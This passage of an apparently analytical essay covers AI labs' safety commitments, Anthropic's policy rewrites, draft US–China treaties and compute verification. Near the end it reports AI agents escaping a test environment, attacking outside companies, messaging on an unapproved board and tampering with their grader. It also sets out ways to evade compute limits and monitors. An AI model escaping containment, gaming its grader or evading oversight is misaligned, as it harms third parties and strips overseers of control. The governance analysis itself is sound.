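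The third step is the important one because it makes rivals stop too, so a lab with a dangerous model doesn't fall behind by stopping. But it also gives each lab a reason to test leniently, since a failed test halts everyone's work, including its own. The shared auditor reduces that temptation. However, the auditor would have to see every member's best models, and a warning to rivals would reveal what the leading lab had just achieved. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in arms control.

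Alaga and Schuett considered the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law. No group of labs adopted it. Instead, the companies made parallel promises to governments, with each company responsible only for its own.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and help outsiders report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' limitations, study risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as disease. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. None of the commitments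 required a company to slow down, and the White House attached no penalty to breaking one.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include the Chinese developer Zhipu, so the promise to stop covered companies in both the United States and China. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it measured its models' risks. But each company also chose its own danger thresholds, so it could decide how demanding its promise was after signing.

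There was no legal penalty for breaking these commitments either. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, fewer than had signed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the usual safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied this, and no further action followed.

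### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is one of two studies that have tried to measure how well companies kept their promises. It scores the 16 White House signatories on what they have publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric for the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading labs, all scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

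Those zeros are hard to interpret. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Apple had also had a year less than the first signatories to act on its commitments. The researchers blame the design of the commitments, which were often too vague to show what would count as keeping them and included no way to monitor companies.

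In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known solutions could have closed much of the shortfall.

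All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and often did not say who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues concede that they scored what the frameworks contain, not what companies do, and that scoring involves judgement. They worked for SaferAI, whose own proposed standard was the benchmark. A less demanding benchmark would have produced higher scores, but phrases such as "may consider" would still not be commitments.

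The two studies' findings are more compatible than their different scores make them appear. OpenAI could score 83% on the White House commitments because meeting them required little that would slow it down. The Seoul pledge did cover stopping, but the resulting documents were too vague for anyone to check.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can now be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A million dollars is a small sum for a frontier lab, and the developer can rewrite the framework.

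### How Anthropic's conditional commitment worked

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy rested on "if-then" commitments, which required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, presented such policies as a concrete alternative to the vague demands of pause campaigners.

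The policy had its first major effect in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would not help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic responded by activating AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included tighter security around model weights and filters to block dangerous questions and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without the policy. He says the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common requirement. He is less sure that the result justified the effort. Karnofsky has a stake in the policy, but his account of how it put pressure on teams is specific enough to be credible.

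Anthropic had already loosened some requirements. In its 2023 policy it had promised to test models every three months, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months after missing one deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written on the day of activation, accused the company of retreating. Anthropic's reasons for each change are plausible, but the changes together show how easily a company can adjust a promise when it is the only party to it.

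### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. It had described the old policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that language. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

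The new policy still contains two promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. First, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. This delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and it has not yet matched them.

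Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind or slightly ahead, which is the most important case in the theory of races. The promise to delay when in the lead ends once the delay has used up that lead. Anthropic is in effect acting like a player in an assurance game, who paces development if everyone else does. That could work among labs that can see each other's safeguards, but a single competitor without such safeguards releases Anthropic from the second promise.

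Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The thresholds had also proved unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. The US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness. A lab acting alone also probably could not meet the higher safety levels, since the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

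Karnofsky adds a reason to do with incentives. The next safety level seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to build that in time without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. Everyone assessing a new model would therefore know that finding it dangerous could stop the company's work. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 relieved the pressure Karnofsky describes partly by dropping that threshold and keeping only a more distant one.

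Anthropic and Karnofsky don't quite agree about the underlying problem. The official policy describes a collective action problem, which a trustworthy agreement could in principle solve. Karnofsky writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that he doesn't find it plausible that the rest of the field would slow down too. If he is right, some competitors would keep racing even if they were sure the others would slow down, and Anthropic's new conditional promises will rarely apply.

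Most of the critics' anger concerned trust. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on when choosing careers. Yudkowsky, whose reaction appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Some commenters also pointed to money, noting that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich and that Karnofsky is married to its president.

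Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. The policy's text partly supports him. A note in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor heading for a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also allowed this if any rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Karnofsky also accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. I think the critics have the stronger argument, because a company that benefits from a reputation for binding itself should correct people who overstate how tightly it is bound.

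Whether the new policy is better is a closer question. Williams and Freund were hostile at first but changed their minds. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger of its models, including some it uses only internally, every three to six months. Still, a report of high risk will never attract as much attention as a leading lab stopping work, and Anthropic decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

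In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, so a step that had earlier appeared mandatory was now optional.

### When one lab's safeguards depend on another's

Anthropic was not unusual in tying its safeguards to its competitors' behaviour. The main clauses before and after the rewrite compare as follows.

| Framework | When competitors' conduct lowers the standard | Conditions attached |
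|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic presses the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment and checks that it adds little danger |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None specified |
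| Meta, 2025 | Its highest danger level covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe | None, because a danger that other models already pose does not count |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The standard starts lower and rises if rivals are safe or Anthropic is well ahead | Where rivals' risks help to justify going ahead, the board must approve the Risk Report |

OpenAI's clause is the most careful of these because it requires the company to tell the public that it is relaxing its safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's and Meta's versions, an outsider might never learn that a competitor's behaviour had changed the decision.

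Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If one lab releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second might relax its own safeguards in response, and a third could then cite both. Each step adds little risk beyond what is already on the market, so each lab can claim to be acting reasonably.

The threat of retaliation deters a firm from cheating on an agreement when the firm itself would suffer from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps its development slow because its rival will speed up if the firm cheats. The labs could argue that agreements between rivals normally rely on this kind of reciprocity. But if other labs respond to a careless lab by removing their own filters against weapons questions, most of the harm falls on the public.

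### The limits of a promise made alone

Between 2018 and early 2026, no lab announced that one of its own promises had forced it to stop training a model. The promises may have been empty, or perhaps no model had yet crossed a line that required stopping. Anthropic's record suggests something in between. It met the ASL-3 requirements, at what it calls a reasonable cost, but rewrote the later ones before they could require it to pause. OpenAI left out its promise to step aside when it believed AGI was much closer than in 2018, and nobody outside either company had the power to object to these changes.

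A lab can also slow down without having promised to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and paused general releases of new advanced models. Its own policy did not require it to do so. That makes it harder to argue that labs always give in to commercial pressure, but because the restraint is voluntary, it lasts only as long as management wants it to.

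The labs never tried what Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a promise that would also hold back a lab's rivals. Every promise in these years bound one company at a time, even when many companies signed the same document, and the White House Accord of September 2026 would again be voluntary. The record is therefore good evidence against relying on a single lab's word, but much weaker evidence about whether labs would keep a promise that also restrained their rivals.

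## Treaty proposals between states and the problem of cheating, 2023 to mid-2026

A treaty would cover more labs than a company's promise, because a government that signs it can hold every lab on its territory to the same limit. But governments cheat too, and no higher authority can reliably punish them. Researchers and campaigners have written detailed draft treaties, which differ most over how states would detect a violation and what would happen next.

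Most drafts limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip carries out. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development with principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The milder *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let labs exceed a compute threshold under strict oversight. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants an international agency to limit the compute used to run models as well as to train them.

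### *A Narrow Path*

The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan assumes that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and aims to stop anyone from building it for 20 years. Countries would first pass laws against dangerous development at home. They would then create international institutions to stop rivalry between countries from undermining those laws, and finally develop a science of powerful AI that people can control.

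ControlAI's proposal would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and regulate it from 10²⁵, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight treaty proposals. National regulators would license developers and could stop a training run, revoke a licence, prosecute individuals or dissolve a company.

The plan also forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. ControlAI says it narrowed this rule to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by human programmers. The narrower rule exempts most ordinary software but hardly anything a frontier lab makes. One reader answered that the definition still covers nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT.

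States would join partly to take part in a joint research project and share its benefits. That is a modest offer to a country whose companies already lead. The offer also comes late, since the first countries to pass the laws would give up development before there were international penalties for cheating.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a stricter draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²². GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so nobody could train a new model with even a tenth of GPT-4's compute. People could keep using existing models.

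The draft treaty would require owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or equivalent hardware, to move them into monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide, but it would allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous consent. Its technical body would track chips, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run on site. A country under suspicion would have five days to respond to an inquiry. Penalties would range from closer monitoring and loss of hardware to sanctions and, in an emergency or if all else failed, a cyber or military attack on the facility. A member could leave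 on 12 months' notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

In MIRI's summary, the Council approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspicious sites) and confirms violations. Because it must decide unanimously, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, whereas the snapback in the Iran deal protected against a veto. The draft works around this by letting any member with credible evidence act alone, with the Council reviewing whether a cyber or military attack was necessary and proportionate. Enforcement between the United States and China therefore depends on what action each is willing to take against the other.

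Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join the agreement because members could use AI chips for permitted work, while non-members could not buy them. The two founding countries would instead have to be motivated by fear of superintelligence in anyone's hands, including their own. Scher and colleagues admit that in 2025 neither country feared it enough to sign.

### Deterrence by sabotage

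*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, relies on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three expect a state to sabotage a rival that it sees making a bid for AI dominance, and they expect this threat to deter both sides from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

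A state could start with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. This requires no treaty and little trust. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up in this situation by default, and cites as precedents Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. The results were mixed. Germany never got a bomb, though it had other difficulties, and Iran and North Korea continued their programmes.

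Deterrence is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states may learn to protect their projects against hacking and covert sabotage. A rival would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing, which is dangerous when both states have nuclear weapons. The doctrine also has no agreed threshold for an attack. Progress in a lab is gradual, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable, so a state might not know which training run would provoke an attack.

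| | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft treaty | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, and AI that improves AI | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Any project that a rival sees as a bid for dominance |
| **Enforcer** | National regulators, later international bodies | A US–China council, its technical body and each state's own agencies | Rival states |
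| **Penalty** | Loss of licence, prosecution or closure | Loss of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, attack | Sabotage, from hacking to missile strikes |
| **Reason to comply** | Safety and a share in joint research | Assurance about the rival and access to chips | Fear of attack |

A newer plan would let development continue under supervision. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for a US–China "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and reveal "everything but the model weights". Commercial audiences might find this easier to accept than a ban, but inspectors would have a harder job because they would have to judge how fast permitted work was moving rather than look for prohibited work.

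### How many chips, for how many days

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP means little until it is turned into hardware. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations per second. If training uses half of that capacity, each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. The time to reach a limit is then

days = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 8.64 × 10¹⁹).

For 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 chips, that comes to about 11.6 days.

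| Limit | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI, monitored) | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI, banned) | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, regulated) | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, banned) | 2,000 years | 32 years | 4 months |

MIRI's draft allows groups of up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities. One such group would take two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a cheater could split the work across many sites. A hundred hidden sites with 16 chips each could reach that level in about a week if they worked together perfectly. Chips in different buildings exchange data slowly, but even if they spent half their time waiting, the run would take only two weeks, on hardware worth about $50 million. This is why the draft restricts research on training across separate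 sites.

A lab could also evade the limit by training a model to just below it, declaring the run finished, and then starting another run from the same weights. An inspector therefore has to count the compute from every run that went into a model. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by setting a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training (the further training a model gets after its main run).

Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Sixteen chips could then train it in nine days, and a few months later the compute needed would fall below the level at which MIRI's draft requires any monitoring. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind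 today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. MIRI chose the same threshold two years later. If algorithms had kept improving on trend, a run of that size could by then have produced a model that needed nine times as much compute in 2023. Aguirre's proposed agency and MIRI's proposed technical body could both lower their limits, but more sites, including smaller ones, would then be capable of violating them. MIRI also proposes restricting research to slow algorithmic progress.

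### Finding the chips

Verification has to start with locating the chips, since nobody can check what a chip is doing without knowing where it is. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can produce them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record every new AI chip and follow it to a monitored facility. MIRI's draft would require any chip factory that inspectors could not monitor to close.

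*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes several ways to check that a chip stays where its owner says it is. Inspectors can view a data centre by video, a fairly established method. They could also ask an owner at short notice to send back chips picked at random. A less intrusive test measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds can be no more than about 300 kilometres away. An owner can delay the response to make a chip look further away, but not closer.

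Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, identified the buildings that house just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to other owners, some of them unknown. An intelligence service could do better than a research group using public sources, but some facilities could still stay hidden.

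Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips would use about a tenth of that power and could break MIRI's ban in 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as limits fall, searching for hidden sites will become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known facilities does. They also find that the eight proposals focus more on known facilities.

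Still, a state that secretly broke the limit would not necessarily get ahead. At present, a secret 10²⁴ FLOP run would probably produce a model weaker than many that the other side is still allowed to use. If a decisive advance takes 10²⁷ FLOP, even 10,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to reach it. That would give spies and inspectors ample time to find them, but with algorithms improving threefold each year, the time needed would shrink to about six weeks after three years. Preventing this is the best argument for restrictions on research, which are among the least popular parts of MIRI's plan.

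### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can visit a data centre once they know its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as feasible today, with nuclear inspections as the obvious model. But inspections take many people, and occasional visits can't show what happens between them. The review also quotes a judgement that the most demanding form of audit, which adds continuous monitoring for deliberate deception, is not yet feasible.

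Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check a declared training run. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The lab would keep a record of the run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the run and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. A lab that had secretly trained a second model would have fingerprints it couldn't explain. The method needs chips that owners can't tamper with, and it only works for chips that inspectors know about.

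Other methods monitor the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI explored in 2024 how external networking equipment could cap that exchange, so that a cluster could serve customers but not train a frontier model. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They warned that engineers had yet to build or test much of the technology.

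*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would not require a processor that both countries trust, which matters because each would suspect the other's chips of hiding a back door. However, no monitor can rule out disguised work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that users, or AI models themselves, might make forbidden work look permitted, much as people now trick chatbot filters.

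People can reveal secret AI projects that monitoring of hardware misses. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Far fewer could lead it. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* cites the head of Amazon's AGI lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. Inspectors could interview such people, and intelligence services could notice if several of them disappeared from public life. Whistleblowers would have confidential channels, but those protections would be worth less to a Chinese engineer who risks prison for talking to foreigners. Recursive self-improvement could also reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project.

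| Task | In use or ready now | New or still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Sales records, video inspection, satellite images of large sites | Random return requests, signal-delay tests |
| Checking known data centres | On-site inspectors, cameras | Tamper-resistant chip logs, network monitors |
| Checking declared runs | Supervised review of code and data | Reliable matching of repeated runs to chip records |
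| Finding secret projects | National intelligence, interviews | Dependable detection of small sites |

### The hawkish objections

Hawks doubt that China would keep its word. Supporters of a treaty reply that verification exists because neither side trusts the other, and that China would worry just as much about American cheating. But verification works better for large data centres than for small ones, and it doesn't address open defiance. A government that expelled the inspectors and seized 100,000 monitored chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in four months, whereas the Iran nuclear deal was meant to give a year's warning. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving chips in existence shortens the warning time. Destroying them could extend it to a decade or more, but at a far greater economic cost.

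A hawk may also ask why the country in the lead should stop. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They think the lead is worth little if nobody can control superintelligence, and estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Someone who expects labs to solve the control problem will value the lead much more, and better inspections won't settle that disagreement.

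The treaty would let countries keep their existing models but stop everyone from training comparable new ones, so the country with the best models at signing would start with a lead. That could reassure Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to delay signing until its own models are better.

Hawks also fear that inspectors would learn secrets. MIRI's draft would put a Chinese inspector on site at American training runs. Supervised visits and logged access reduce this risk. Monitors that report only one fact would reduce it further, but they still need the most work. A ban would carry less of this risk than a slowdown because there would be fewer new frontier techniques for an inspector to see.

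Another problem is countries that never join. *Article I*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The world has lived with those exceptions, but people who think one uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal can't accept any, which is why MIRI's draft allows force against non-members.

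### Do export controls help or hurt?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it loosened the rules in late 2025. Some advocates of a pause think these controls make a deal more likely. They argue that China has little reason to accept a joint limit while it has a good chance of winning the race, but that a limit on both sides becomes attractive if it is short of chips and falling behind. On this view, the United States should offer to relax the controls only as part of an agreement, as it would with weapons. They add that removing the controls now would not undo the diplomatic damage already done.

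Opponents reply that the United States already has plenty of power over China and that trust is scarcer. They say AI chips are more like oil or steel than fighter jets because most of their uses are civilian, and that countries treat an oil embargo as a hostile act. They also argue that lost trust can return. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, yet in 2000 Congress approved permanent normal trade relations with China.

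The two sides are partly describing different games. Pressure can help in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game a slowdown depends on trust, which pressure can destroy if it looks like an attempt to keep China weak.

Chip restrictions also work as leverage only if an agreement would ease them. Amodei's plan combined pacing with continued export controls, which gives China little reason to accept. China would have more to gain under MIRI's draft, because members could use chips under inspection and only outsiders would lose access. But that access becomes less valuable as Chinese companies learn to make their own advanced chips, and a self-sufficient China would also lose less by leaving a treaty it had signed.

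*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that governments could use export controls to test chip-tracking methods, then use those methods to monitor an international agreement. But China might be slow to trust equipment that the United States first developed to enforce restrictions against it.

### How a one-party state would carry out a treaty

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators independent enough to shut down powerful companies. China has none, because the Communist Party has authority over every regulator. A Chinese agency might enforce the treaty strictly at first, then overlook an under-reported training run when a favoured lab and its political allies complained.

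Local governments are another weak point, because their officials gain from the growth and prestige that a successful AI lab brings. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province that wanted to protect its data centres could resist a treaty in the same way. Companies' own oversight committees wouldn't help much if they lacked the power to challenge management. A lab could use grey-market chips to train several models, each below the limit, and then combine them while appearing fully compliant on paper.

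None of this rules out a treaty with China. International inspectors already work with Chinese nuclear authorities, which are competent but not independent of the Party. Central control could even help, since a leadership that wanted to enforce a limit could use the Party committees inside technology companies. This criticism applies less to MIRI's draft than to *A Narrow Path*, because MIRI's draft would have foreign inspectors check Chinese facilities directly.

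Inspectors can't stop a national leadership, whether in a democracy or a one-party state, from deciding that the treaty no longer serves its interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. MIRI therefore suggests starting with promises that the two countries could test without giving up much, such as not using AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of large training runs, and try out inspections together before either gave up anything it could not quickly rebuild.

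## The labs' call to slow down, July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, while testing how well they could exploit flaws in software. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agents' usual safeguards. About 1,200 agents escaped from their closed environment. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Axios reported that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

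The attack did little damage, but it gave people who worried about AI a real incident to cite as well as forecasts. Holland & Knight call it the first verifiable case of a major lab losing control of its own model during a structured test. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Its models had shared a message board for months during training, and the company noticed only after the attack, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Altman, who had long favoured moving fast, said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published, called such behaviour a "warning shot".

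The timing also helped, because many Americans were already angry about data centres. The writer Jasmine Sun argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that over the summer this anger merged with the safety researchers' fears. Before that, many people on the left had distrusted the researchers, whom they saw as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies.

### The employees' letter

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. A week later, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the signature list from that day has 1,134 names, 267 of them withheld from the public. The count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. The signatories worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, among others (Nolan, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the lab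 Safe Superintelligence.

The employees wanted the US government to help develop the technical and political tools for slowing down in case they were ever needed, but they weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that the leading companies think they are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for doing it together don't exist.

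This modest request allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether a slowdown would ever be wise. It also made the letter easy for companies to support. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, placed the need to pace "at some point in the future". Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and neither company had to change its plans to do so.

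### Amodei's case for slowing down now

By September Amodei thought the need to slow down had already arrived. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had quit the industry and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to control them. The second was the July attack. He argued that a group of agents with the same faulty goals but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

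His forecast that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months drew the most attention. Il Foglio objects that he never explains how he reached it, and that the agents had misbehaved on a test range with safeguards turned off. The first objection is fair, since the July attack does not show when a more dangerous one will be possible. The second is weaker, because the agents left the test range and attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task. That is good evidence that containment can fail, whether or not his forecast is right.

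Amodei also explained why he wanted to slow down in 2026 when he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He said the older models were too limited to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers can find out why and test remedies. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if labs used it well.

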